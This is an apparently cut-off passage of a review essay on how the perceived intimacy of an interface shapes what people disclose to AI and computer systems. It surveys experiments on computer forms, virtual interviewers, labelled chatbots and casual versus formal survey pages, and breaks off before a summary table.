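# How the perceived intimacy of an interface changes what people disclose to AI

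## What makes an interface feel intimate, and why that might change what people say

Self-disclosure means sharing personal facts, experiences, opinions or feelings with a person or machine. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked whether people disclose more to a computer than to another person, first using psychiatric interviews on a terminal and later using surveys, websites and voice agents. Chatbots broaden the question because the same language model can appear as a bare text box, a bank's help desk or a friend with a name and a face, and people tell it about their illnesses, debts and quarrels in every form. Does the version that feels private and personal draw out more, and riskier, disclosure, and do people then rely more on its answers?

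A man who has drunk heavily since he lost his job might enter 12 under "alcoholic drinks per week" on a hospital's intake form. A few nights later, in bed, he might tell a chatbot on his phone that he drinks most of a bottle of vodka a day, that his wife does not know, and that he drove the children to school on Tuesday when he should not have. He might then ask whether he can just stop tomorrow. His answers differ partly because the form has one small box, while the chatbot lets him write at length. But the form also carries the hospital's logo and will go to a nurse, whereas the chatbot replies at once in a friendly tone, and nobody else seems to be there.

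Psychologists describe disclosure along two dimensions. Breadth is how many personal topics a person covers, and depth is how private or emotionally exposing each one is. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised language models affect people over time, also counts the detail within a topic and the time spent on it towards breadth. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) grades depth by how sensitive the information is, whatever the topic. Its levels range from public matters such as the weather or upcoming plans, through preferences and daily habits, to statements that could expose the speaker. The man told both the form and the chatbot about his drinking, but at very different depths, and his disclosure in the chat was also broader because he mentioned his marriage and his children.

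Depth is a poor guide to harm, though. A bank card number is a very shallow disclosure, but a thief can use it to empty the account, while an old grief may be very deep and of no use to anyone else. Exposure stakes are the harm that could follow if the information reached the wrong people, as when the remark about the school run reaches a family court. Response stakes are the harm a bad answer from the AI could cause. The man's last question has high response stakes because stopping suddenly after long heavy drinking can cause seizures, and an AI that cheerfully encouraged him could put him in hospital. How much harm a bad answer does depends on reliance, which means accepting or acting on what the AI says. Overreliance means accepting or acting on an answer that is wrong or unsuitable.

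### The cues that make a setting feel private

Perceived intimacy is how private, informal and personally close an interaction feels to the user. A chat can feel like a diary even while a company stores every line of it. This impression comes from interface cues, which are features of the design or the conversation that signal how private, formal or human the setting is. The phone chat at night combines at least six of them. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) warned against treating "computer interview" as a single category, because computer forms were already acquiring speech, animation and faces, and concluded that researchers would have to find out which features matter. That advice applies even more to chatbots, because a designer can change each cue separately.

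Visual formality, the most obvious feature, comes from logos, layout, typefaces and official wording. Conversational tone is separate, since a hospital's sober web page can host a bot that opens with "hey, rough night?" Human-likeness comes from anthropomorphic cues, which invite people to treat a system as human, such as a name, a face, a voice or talk of its own feelings.

How intimate an interface feels also depends on the device and on whether people speak or type. A phone in the hand is more private than a shared desktop. *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a paper on timing and pauses in conversational agents, notes that small sounds like "hmm" and "yeah" make people feel that a voice agent has heard them. But anyone in the next room can overhear speech, so a voice interface may feel both closer and less private.

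A chatbot that recalls last week's conversation can seem to know its user, but precise recall also raises privacy concerns, as Cox (2025) notes in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (conversational user interfaces). Some users of a chatbot that kept no memory between sessions told Cox's team that they had not felt judged, and one compared using it to writing a journal with helpful prompts.

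The remaining factor is the apparent audience, meaning whoever seems to be on the other end. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) distinguishes telling things *to* a computer from telling things *through* one to other people. The intake form is clearly the second kind, because a nurse will read it. With a chatbot, no one else seems to be listening. Chiu and Foote (2026), who interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, use communication researcher Philipp Masur's distinction between horizontal privacy, which concerns other individuals, and vertical privacy, which concerns companies and governments. On a social network, the friend and the platform are different parties, but a companion app's company runs the "friend", so it automatically holds a record of whatever the user confides.

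Companion use means treating a chatbot as a friend or confidant, rather than as an assistant that does tasks or an advisor that gives guidance. One participant in Chiu and Foote's interviews gave two different reasons for opening up to her Replika. She said she could get support from it much like that of real friends, and that it was easier to talk to because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". People may confide in a friend because they share a history and expect care, but they may also confide in a stranger on a plane, who doesn't know them and will soon be gone. Feeling close and feeling anonymous both lead to disclosure, but a design change can strengthen one and damage the other. Memory is the clearest example, because a chatbot that remembers everything may come to feel like a friend but can no longer feel like a stranger. A university student quoted in *Investigating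 In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) seems to want some closeness and some anonymity. Typing out worries to ChatGPT felt like telling someone, and those worries included fears the student would find hard to share with a close friend.

### ELIZA, the first known case

People confided in chatbots long before the programs worked well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program looked for a keyword in what the user typed and used a template to rearrange the sentence, so that "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or reused something from earlier. Its best-known script imitated a therapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the choice of role. When a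 psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. Users of the program likewise supply the understanding themselves, and so keep a "sense of being heard and understood".

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew what it was. She asked to try it, and *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) reports that after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

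Berry and Ciston (2024), who work on the ELIZA archives, point out that later writers often merge the secretary with the "young lady" of the famous published dialogue, and that surviving drafts show someone tidied up that dialogue before publication. They accept that the secretary used the program. The story is a single anecdote told by the program's author, but it shows how few cues people may need before they confide in a program, since ELIZA had no face or voice, only a tone and a role. The secretary sent the human away, perhaps because the machine did not count as a listener at all, or perhaps because it counted as the kind of listener one talks to in private. Researchers' later explanations divide along much the same line.

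### Four accounts and their rival predictions

One explanation is that people hold back because they fear a listener's judgment, and a computer gives few signs that anyone is judging them. Weisband and Kiesler argued that without social context cues, such as a listener's face, respondents feel less anxious about evaluation and care less about looking good. They predicted that the computer's advantage in eliciting disclosure would be larger over a live interviewer than over a paper form, larger for sensitive questions, and larger when the respondent sits alone. The studies they pooled mostly supported these predictions. However, they had tested the explanation only indirectly, and said that someone still needed to measure whether computers affect people's answers by changing how they feel.

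If this account is right, anthropomorphic cues discourage disclosure because each one makes users feel they might be judged. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues specifically about generative AI that users may hold back more from shame the more human a system seems, and that a machine without emotions can free people to say the worst. A casual tone would encourage disclosure only to the extent that it made a bad reaction seem unlikely.

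The "computers are social actors" account holds that people treat computers as they treat other people. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". By "mindlessly" they mean out of habit. Words and turn-taking trigger the routines people use with each other, even in someone who would find it absurd to be polite to a machine. This habit could make people disclose either more or less to a human-like chatbot, because people return a confidence with a confidence but also keep embarrassing facts from new acquaintances. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) concludes that students interviewed aloud by an AI should give fuller answers but may also shade them to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Because the account can explain both outcomes,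 it is hard to refute unless researchers say beforehand which rule a cue will trigger. The habit may also not last, since researchers who repeated early experiments about thirty years later found that people no longer responded socially to desktop computers. That result may not carry over to fluent chatbots, which are very different from desktop computers.

Social penetration theory, proposed by the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor in 1973, describes how relationships deepen over time. It compares people to onions. Two people reveal their outer layers first and go deeper as long as the gains seem to outweigh the risks, with each step roughly matching the depth of the other person's last one. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) applied the idea to computers and identified two factors that affect intimate answers, reciprocity (whether the computer offers information about itself)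 and sequence (the order in which the questions arrive). On this account, a friendly chatbot should draw out little extra disclosure on the first evening unless it offers something of its own, and the difference between it and a less friendly one should grow over weeks.

A chatbot has no personal history to reveal and risks nothing by talking about itself, so it can only imitate reciprocal self-disclosure. The imitation may be enough, but *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reports, from earlier experiments, that a chatbot's self-disclosure helps only when it is relevant and seems appropriate. A more basic problem for the theory is that people sometimes confide in a stranger on a plane, whom they never expect to see again, without sharing more superficial things first.

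The remaining explanation is privacy concern, a person's worry at a given moment about who may see or use what they reveal. Most people's level of concern isn't fixed. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015), a review of the research, argues that people are often unsure what will follow from revealing something and how much they would mind, so they look to the setting for cues. These cues can be useless for judging risk. People disclose more intimate information in warm, softly lit rooms than under fluorescent lights, and they have admitted more on an unprofessional-looking web page than on a formal one that others judged safer. Even a truthful promise of confidentiality can make people more guarded, because it reminds them that there is something to worry about.

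On this account, a casual chatbot has an advantage in eliciting disclosure because it never mentions privacy, however human-like it seems. Legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), argues instead that the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do is consistent with choices made on incomplete information. He recommends more transparency, together with rules that let people adjust as circumstances change. If incomplete information fully explains the gap, clear information should bring people's behaviour into line with their stated preferences. But if people partly form their preferences in the moment, even well-informed users will still tell the casual chatbot more.

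More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person at once. A designer can distinguish them by changing one feature of the interface at a time.

| Change to the chatbot | Fear of judgment | Computers as social actors | Social penetration | Hints from the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a face or human voice | Less disclosure | More or less, depending on the rule it triggers | Little change at first contact | Depends on whether it suggests a chat or an interview |
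| Have it "confide" first | No gain, perhaps a loss | More | More, if the depth matches | More, since openness looks normal |
| Let it remember past talks | Less, since the listener can now form a view | More like talking to an acquaintance | More, over weeks | Less, if recall draws attention to storage |
| Make the page look casual | Little change | Little change | Little change | More |
| Promise confidentiality | More | More, if people take it as a friend's promise | Little change | Possibly less |

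Some of these cells are extrapolations, since Altman and Taylor wrote about pairs of people. The same change may also affect different people in opposite ways. Cox finds conflicting results on whether a stronger social presence helps or hurts, and emphasizes users' existing beliefs, such as whether they see a chatbot as a tool or a conversational partner. An average across both groups could be near zero even if the change had a real effect on each.

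### How to read the studies

If a survey finds that people who use companion apps disclose more than people who use plain assistants, the app may be responsible, but it is just as possible that lonely people choose companion apps and also have more they want to talk about. Random assignment deals with this problem because the experimenter decides by chance who gets which version, so the groups are alike on average before they start. It also helps when researchers can't check what people report. They can seldom verify how much anyone drinks, for example, but two large random groups will drink about the same amount, so if one group reports more, the interface changed the reporting. When the behaviour is embarrassing, researchers usually assume that the higher figure is the more honest one, but a setting that makes people candid could also make them careless or boastful.

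The usual measure of how much an interface changed things is the effect size, d. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

d = (average in group A − average in group B) / standard deviation

If people admit to 7 embarrassing acts on a list when a chatbot asks and to 6 when a form asks, and the standard deviation is 3, then d is 0.33. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Weisband and Kiesler also found an average of 0.33 when they compared computers with interviews and paper in a meta-analysis, which pooled 39 studies. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 means that the typical person in the more open group discloses more than about 63 per cent of the other group. The two groups overlap so much that you couldn't reliably tell from one person's answers which version they had used. The size of d also doesn't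 show how much a disclosure matters. A small change in how many people mention suicidal thoughts may matter far more than a large change in how many describe their morning routine.

What a study counts as disclosure also matters. Researchers may ask people what they *would* tell a chatbot, ask them afterwards how much they think they told it, or examine what they typed. *Tailored to you* uses the last two measures, with questionnaires and software that detects personal information in the messages. These measures can give different results. In one comparison that Acquisti and colleagues describe, 48 per cent of the people most worried about strangers learning their sexual orientation, political views and partner's name had made their sexual orientation public online.

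Observed behaviour also has limits as evidence. Messages have to be graded for depth, and the language models that *Beyond Small Talk* uses for this may give different grades. Conversation logs, the stored records of real exchanges between users and a deployed system, lack random assignment because users chose the system for their own reasons. They also contain only what people sent. If the man with the vodka had typed the sentence about the school run and then deleted it, the log would include his worry about drinking but no sign that he had held anything back.

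## Experiments comparing a machine with a human listener

Most of the evidence that people open up to machines comes from studies that gave questionnaires or interviews to some people on a computer and asked others the same questions on paper or through an interviewer. In most of these studies the computer did little more than display a question and record the answer. They are a good place to start because they leave out tone, personality and memory. If people tell such a plain machine more, the reason must be the computer itself or the absence of a person.

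### Computer forms

Weisband and Kiesler pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. The average effect of d = 0.33 is fairly precise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), but results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Excluding six studies with extreme results lowered the average to 0.21 and left the rest reasonably consistent, so the typical study found a small effect.

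Weisband and Kiesler then divided the studies in several ways to see where the effect was larger.

| How the studies differed | Larger effect (d) | Smaller effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer replaced | Face-to-face interview: 0.62 | Paper form: 0.20 |
| What the questions asked about | Sensitive matters: 0.35 | Other matters: 0.16 |
| Whether the respondent had company | Alone: 0.26 | With others: 0.15 |
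| When the study appeared | 1969–1982: 0.63 | 1983–1986: 0.28 |

Chance could explain the difference between sitting alone and having company, but not the other three.

The comparison between interviews and paper forms matters most for chatbots, because a paper form also lets people answer without facing anyone. If a computer's advantage is 0.62 over an interviewer but only 0.20 over paper, then most of its advantage over the interviewer comes from the interviewer's absence. This estimate is rough, because only six of the 39 studies compared the computer with both. Still, the machine itself seems to have a small additional effect.

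Weisband and Kiesler counted a question as sensitive if casual acquaintances or colleagues would not normally discuss the answer, as with mental health, drug use or a criminal record. Medical and psychiatric patients also showed a larger effect than students or other adults. The researchers had predicted this because other people's decisions strongly affect patients' lives, and an unwelcome answer could have worse consequences for them. They acknowledged that patients may also have known less about computers.

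The effect shrank unevenly over the years, from 0.63 before 1983 to 0.28 in the mid-1980s, then rose to 0.44 between 1987 and 1991 and fell again in the last three years covered. The decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. There is only poor evidence that the effect shrank because people had grown used to computers and learned to be careful. The effect was at least as large among students, who should have known computers best, as among other adults. The review also cites a finding that computer scientists, who presumably know where the data go, disclose even more to a computer than other people do.

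Changes in screen design may be a better explanation. Early programs often made people type commands and did not let them go back and correct an answer, so some of the extra disclosure in the older studies may be answers people would have deleted if they could. Later programs looked like printed tests, with buttons and blanks, and may have made people feel tested. Weisband and Kiesler could not check this because few researchers had described their screens in enough detail. If they were right, a chatbot could bring back some of the lost effect, since it doesn't look like a test.

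Three years later the same two researchers, with Richman and Drasgow, published a second meta-analysis and found almost no overall difference between computer and paper. The second review dealt mainly with personality scales and measures of social desirability, which pick up how flattering a picture people give of themselves, so it doesn't overturn the first. A man who agrees that he never regrets his decisions may be vain, but he is not hiding anything that could lose him his job, so a more private way of answering won't change much.

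Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, drew attention to this difference and pooled only studies of things people had done or suffered: alcohol and drug use, sex, crime, abuse, and attempted suicide. The 48 samples included more than 125,000 people, all of whom answered anonymously and without an interviewer. On average, people reported these things about 1.19 times as often on a computer as on paper, so if 10 per cent of people admit to something on paper, about 12 per cent admit to it on a screen. This converts to a d of roughly 0.1.

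The ratio was highest for sexual behaviour (1.29), followed by substance use (1.17). It was lower for crime and victimisation, and chance could explain both of those results. A statistical model fitted to the American surveys predicted a bigger gap between computer and paper for heroin or cocaine (1.63) than for smoking or drinking (1.43). These predictions are higher than the overall average partly because they apply to 2008, near the end of the period, when the effect was rising again. Gnambs and Kaspar, who fitted the model, estimate that the effect fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000 and recovered to 1.19 by 2005, so it did not simply fade as people became familiar with computers.

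The presence of other people made the largest difference in this model. The predicted ratio was 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for people with other test-takers around them. But the effect depends on who is present and what they can see. In earlier research that Gnambs and Kaspar review, teenagers reported less drinking and marijuana use when their parents were present if they answered on paper, but not on a computer. In a classroom, however, a neighbour can glance at the screen. The same review describes evidence that people find paper and computer surveys equally anonymous, but think a computer is better at keeping their answers from the people around them. This horizontal privacy does not concern whoever runs the server.

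Given these differences, the three meta-analyses are reasonably consistent. The computer's advantage over paper in eliciting disclosure has an effect size of about 0.2 in a collection with many psychiatric tests and patients, about 0.1 for anonymous reports of risky behaviour, and almost zero for personality scales. Only face-to-face interviews elicit much less disclosure than computers. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded surveys that identified respondents because earlier research suggested that computers outperform paper only when answers are anonymous. People who log in to a chatbot with their own email address are not anonymous, although they may feel that they are.

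The extra admissions also seem to be mostly true. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a few studies that checked answers against records or laboratory tests. In one, university records showed that former students hid fewer bad grades from a web survey than from a telephone interviewer. In another, biological tests matched people's reports of drug use better when they had answered on a computer than when they had answered on paper. But there is also evidence that anonymity can lead people to report more bad behaviour but less accurately, perhaps because nobody will hold them to what they say.

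### An interviewer on a screen

A form does not react to what people tell it, but a machine that nods and expresses sympathy might make them feel watched again, and the form's advantage over an interviewer could disappear. In 2014 Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer*, using an animated woman who interviewed people aloud from a screen. She asked where they came from and how easily they slept, followed up on their answers and offered remarks like "I'm sorry to hear that".

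The researchers thought three things determine how candid people are in an interview: whether another person is in the room, whether they believe someone is judging their answers at that moment, and whether they feel some rapport. A face-to-face interview has all three, while a form has none. A survey technique from the early 1990s isolates the effect of believing one is being judged. The interviewer sits opposite the respondent and asks the question, but the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will open the envelope later.

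Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk with a virtual interviewer. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in the next room was controlling her like a puppet and could see and hear them. Independently of what participants were told, a person operated the interviewer in some sessions and software did in the rest.

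People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged and scored lower on a questionnaire measuring how hard people try to make a good impression (d = 0.37). Whether a person or software actually chose the replies had no effect on either measure. The paper reports d = 0.75 for fear of judgment, but the averages and standard errors printed beside it imply an effect of about 0.4.

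The results also call for caution because the researchers dropped more than a third of the people they had recruited, apparently in most cases because their answer about who had controlled the interviewer did not match the story they had heard. People who doubted the story about the computer may differ from people who doubted the story about the puppet, so removing both can undermine the random assignment.

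All of these measures are self-reports of how people felt, as Gratch and colleagues acknowledge. In a fuller version of the study, published in a psychology journal the same year, people who believed they were talking to a computer showed more sadness on their faces, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. These observations are closer to behaviour, but the ratings still measure willingness, not how much anyone revealed. One participant who had heard about the colleague next door complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

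News reports described the result too broadly. Hatmaker, in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*, wrote that people are far more likely to confide in a virtual human than in a real one. But both groups in the experiment talked to the same animated woman, and neither talked to a real interviewer. Only the belief that no one was listening in made participants less guarded. The measures also don't show whether any answer was true.

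In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) had 55 Japanese university students each do two mental health interviews in random order. One was alone with a talking virtual agent, and the other was with a male clinical psychologist who had more than ten years' experience. The researchers examined what the students said in the interviews. The students told the psychologist about more symptoms and felt more rapport with him, but they told the agent more about sexual symptoms.

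The comparison was uneven because the psychologist followed a different interview protocol, took longer, and asked about the students' whole lives, while the agent asked mainly about the present. He was therefore bound to hear about more symptoms. His longer interview cannot explain why he heard less about sex, though differences in the questions might. This difference fits the form studies, where sexual behaviour showed the largest gap between computer and paper. Yokotani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people reported prostitution, unprotected sex and binge drug use more often in a text-based computer interview than in a face-to-face one.

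### A chatbot or a person at the keyboard

In typed chat, researchers can change what people believe about their conversation partner while keeping everything else the same. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) did this in an experiment with 98 people on an online chat platform. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but a person wrote the replies in both cases. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, those who disclosed to the supposed chatbot benefited as much emotionally, relationally and psychologically as those who disclosed to a human partner. Participants benefited more from talking about feelings than from talking about facts.

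Using hidden people was sensible because few chatbots in 2018 could have held such a conversation, and a clumsy partner would have put people off for reasons unrelated to its being a machine. Current chatbots reply fluently, so the experiment may resemble conversations with them more closely than a test with a real chatbot of that time would have. The main result, which concerns how people felt after disclosing, suggests that confiding in something called a chatbot can be as satisfying as confiding in a person, which might bring people back. It does not show whether people disclose more to a chatbot or to a person.

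In *Digital Confessions*, Croes and colleagues (2024) assigned 286 people to a human or a chatbot, which was either high or low in empathy, and afterwards asked them how intimate their disclosures had been. Neither group reported more intimate disclosures than the other. With 286 people, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.33, the average in the 1996 meta-analysis, but would usually have missed one of 0.1.

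People in that experiment feared the chatbot's judgment less, as the form studies would suggest, but trusted the human more. If fear of judgment makes people hold back and trust makes them open up, these two differences could cancel out and produce the equal averages. Croes and colleagues favour the "computers are social actors" account, in which people apply the same social habits to both partners. Both explanations predict equal averages, so the result can't distinguish between them. Only how anonymous people felt directly affected intimacy, and a designer can make people feel anonymous with a human or a machine.

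Trust seems to matter more when people imagine asking for medical help. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine themselves in a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same exchange, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group read it as a chat with an AI, another as a chat with a doctor, and another as a conversation in the doctor's office. People then rated how likely they would be to disclose private mental health information. Willingness was highest for the doctor in person (4.78), lower for the doctor over chat (4.23) and lowest for the chatbot (3.85). The difference between the doctor in person and the chatbot (d = 0.59) is about as large as the computer's advantage over face-to-face interviews in the older studies,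 but in the opposite direction.

Participants in this experiment only imagined disclosing that they heard voices, and most had probably never heard any, so they were guessing what they would do. Many also seem to have taken the typed doctor for a bot. Asked whether they had chatted with a machine, people who read the exchange with Dr Doe gave an average of 5.12 on a seven-point scale, against 5.92 for MindGuideBot. The experiment can therefore hardly separate a human from a machine in typed chat, and Alsaad and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. It does show that people asked to imagine a consultation prefer the office to the phone. They did not expect to feel less inhibited with the chatbot, which is surprising given the earlier findings about fear of judgment.

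Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes a much smaller experiment in which Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote longer answers to Sam, thought they had disclosed more to him, and found him more comforting. Their answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

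Most of the participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction changed their behaviour even though it did not convince them, which fits Nass and Moon's account of social habits. But each participant met both chatbots and heard both introductions, so they could have guessed what the researchers were interested in and tried to oblige. With only 22 people, a few talkative ones could also strongly affect the results. The topics were personal but not especially shameful, so people had little reason to want a listener who couldn't judge them.

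Sohn, Siemon and Morana (2021) found the opposite pattern in two experiments, reported in *When Live Chats Make Us Disclose More*, where people did not talk to the chat partner at all. They measured what people wrote elsewhere on a page while a live chat window was there or after they had seen one. In the first experiment, 66 people described a product they had bought. Those who saw a chat window appear beside the text box wrote 64 words on average, compared with 92 for those who saw no window. Readers who did not know about the window rated the answers written beside it as less self-disclosing.

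The second experiment used the website of an invented health insurer, with a live chat window on the front page. After seeing it, 124 people requested a quote, which involved answering open questions about their health. They wrote about 29 words if the window had introduced an AI and about 18 if it had introduced a person. The longer answers were not clearly more intimate, since software that scores how personal and unguarded a text is showed no significant difference between the groups.

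Sohn and colleagues also showed some participants a chat window that did not identify anyone. These participants thought it seemed nearly as machine-like as the AI, yet they wrote as little as those who had seen the human. If people held back because they imagined a human listener, this group should have written about as much as the AI group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that even an idle human behind a chat window makes people hold back. Perhaps an explicit statement that no person is present reassures people in a way that merely suspecting it does not. The difference between the AI and human groups is also only just statistically significant, and a new experiment could easily fail to find it.

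### Who tells a machine more

These chat experiments find small and contradictory effects, whereas in the older studies computers beat face-to-face interviewers by 0.62. One reason is that the human in a chat experiment usually types too. Participants don't see anyone's expression with either partner, so most of what made a computer easier to talk to than an interviewer applies to both. The remaining difference is whether the partner is labeled a human or a machine, and the machine label has disadvantages as well as advantages. People may therefore disclose no more to a chatbot than they would to a stranger in a typed conversation, but they will probably disclose more to it than to a nurse interviewing them in person, at least about sex and drugs.

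In Alsaad's experiment, people who imagined a consultation preferred the doctor in person. Part of the conflict with the older studies must arise because participants predicted what they would say instead of saying it. Nobody had to look at the doctor while admitting to hearing voices, so there was no embarrassment for a machine to remove. But the listener's role may matter as well. A doctor can act on an answer that a survey interviewer can only write down, so a patient who wants treatment has a reason to tell the doctor things that he would keep from a researcher.

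So "people open up to machines" is mostly true of people who have something embarrassing to report, would otherwise have to say it to someone's face, and are alone and believe they are anonymous when they answer. It fits patients better than people with little to hide, and it fits poorly when someone mainly wants a listener they can trust to take responsibility for what happens next. The man with the vodka could belong to both groups on the same night. He may find it easier to type that he drove the children to school than to tell a nurse, and still want a doctor in front of him when he asks whether he can safely stop drinking.

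## Experiments on the look of a page and the device in hand

The experiments with virtual interviewers and chat partners changed who, or what, seemed to be listening. To test whether people disclose more in a casual setting than in a formal one, researchers have to keep the listener the same and change only the setting. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) came closest, with four experiments that asked people on a web page whether they had done embarrassing or illegal things. Nobody replied to the answers, so the listener's personality and memory played no part.

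John and colleagues measured the admission rate, the share of questions to which a person answered yes. Someone who wants to hide an act may say no or skip the question but is unlikely to say yes, so a higher rate suggests that people hid less. They left out the consent forms that usually open such studies because they feared a form would make everyone think about privacy before starting.

### Admissions made in passing

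The first experiment varied how the questions worked and kept the page much the same. About 850 readers of a *New York Times* science blog completed a survey called "Test Your Ethics", which asked them to rate how unethical 16 acts were. Seven acts were tame, such as littering, and nine were intrusive, such as cheating on a tax return. Half of the readers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had done each act. The other half saw two copies of the rating scale, one for people who had done the act and one for people who hadn't, and showed which group they were in by choosing which scale to fill in.

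People admitted to 19 per cent of the intrusive acts when they answered directly and 24 per cent when they answered indirectly. Admissions of tax cheating rose from 12.9 to 21.7 per cent, and of false insurance claims from 2.6 to 6.2 per cent. For the tame acts, chance could explain the difference. Some of the increase may come from people who clicked on the upper scale, which was for those who had done the act, without reading its label. But careless clicking would not explain why fewer people admitted to sex with a friend's partner when they answered indirectly. Most readers (88 per cent) had typed in an e-mail address before the questions began, so some admitted to breaking the law after giving an address that could identify them.

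This experiment may resemble chatbot use more closely than the better-known ones that followed. People rarely open a chatbot to confess. Someone who asks how to correct a tax return that left out cash income admits the omission only as background to the question. John and colleagues make a similar comparison with internet searches, which reveal things people never set out to tell anyone.

### A cartoon devil and a university crest

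For the second experiment, the researchers put laptops in buildings at Carnegie Mellon University and offered passing students a candy bar for completing a survey. The 200 who finished it answered the same 15 yes-or-no questions about topics such as drugs, sex and drunk driving, but each saw one of three designs, assigned at random. One had the title "How BAD Are U???" in red, with a cartoon devil. Another had the university's crest and the title "Carnegie Mellon University Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors". The third was a plain white page headed "Survey of Student Behaviors". Every student was informed, by a sign and on the opening screen, that Carnegie Mellon researchers were running the survey, so answering honestly was equally risky on all three pages.

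On one question, 19 of the 65 students who saw the crest page (29.2 per cent) said they had tried to peek at someone else's e-mail account without that person knowing, compared with 17 of 64 on the plain page (26.6 per cent) and 32 of 71 on the devil page (45.1 per cent). If the same share of each group had done it, and everyone who said yes on the devil page was telling the truth, roughly a third of those who had done it in the crest group denied it. But groups this small can easily differ by several people by chance, so the average over all 15 questions is a better guide.

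On average, students admitted to 28 per cent of the acts on the devil page, 21 per cent on the plain page and 17 per cent on the crest page. The devil page differed reliably from both others, but chance could explain the gap between the plain page and the crest page. In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2012) suggests that the law could encourage websites to look more formal wherever they collect personal information, since formality puts people on their guard. In this experiment, the crest page made students little, if any, more cautious than the plain page did. With about 65 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the crest, but a rule against playful design looks better supported than a rule in favour of crests.

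John and colleagues report that students on the devil page were on average 1.98 times as likely to admit to the acts as students on the crest page. Dividing 0.28 by 0.17 gives 1.65. The higher figure is the average of 15 ratios, one for each question, a method that gives great weight to rare acts. Admissions of secretly watching someone undress rose from 4.7 to 19.7 per cent, a ratio of 4.2, while admissions of looking at pornography rose from 67.7 to 81.7 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. Both increases were about 15 percentage points, but the first ratio raises the average and the second lowers it. The ratio of 4.2 also depends on very few people, about 3 on the crest page and 14 on the devil page. The significance tests used each student's overall admission rate, so the finding does not depend on this way of averaging.

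Before the main experiment, 30 other students viewed screenshots of the devil and crest pages and rated how safe it would be to send sensitive information through each. The devil page scored 7.5 and the crest page 20.9. Yet students who answered on the devil page later reported less worry about privacy, averaging 1.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.3 on each of the other pages. People therefore disclosed most on the page that the raters thought less safe. But the raters saw both pages and were told to think about security, while each respondent saw only one page, had no such instructions, and so did not knowingly choose the riskier one. Respondents were also asked about worry only after they had made their admissions, so their answers can't show whether lower worry led to more disclosure or the reverse.

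Students were no more likely to identify themselves on the devil page than on the crest page. About 38 per cent gave an e-mail address on each, compared with 19 per cent on the plain page. A casual look may make people more willing to admit things without making them more willing to identify themselves.

### A shrinking effect

The third experiment tested whether the cartoon made misbehaviour look cool, so that students stopped minding whether anyone knew. In it, 160 students who had not taken the earlier survey answered 12 questions, then rated how intrusive each question was, then rated how "cool" it was to do each thing. Six of the questions were intrusive and six were tame, such as whether the student knew who their state senators were. The devil page raised admissions only for the intrusive questions, from 26 to 33 per cent. Students who saw it found the questions very slightly less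 intrusive, but they did not rate the acts as any cooler.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 769 people around two neighbouring campuses and gave everyone a picture task before the survey. Half distinguished phishing e-mails, which imitate a trusted sender in order to steal passwords or card details, from ordinary spam. The other half picked out endangered fish. After the fish task, people admitted to 33 per cent of the acts on the devil page and 29 per cent on the crest page. After the phishing task, admission rates were the same on both pages.

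This is the best evidence that the devil page works by keeping people from thinking about privacy. Phishing e-mails have nothing to do with being judged, so a fear of judgment would not explain why looking at them cancelled the page's effect. But the statistical support is thin. The test for whether the picture task changed the page's effect only just reaches significance, and people who had looked at phishing e-mails did not admit to reliably less overall.

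The table shows how the results compare. The published test statistics imply the values of d in the last column, which are approximate.

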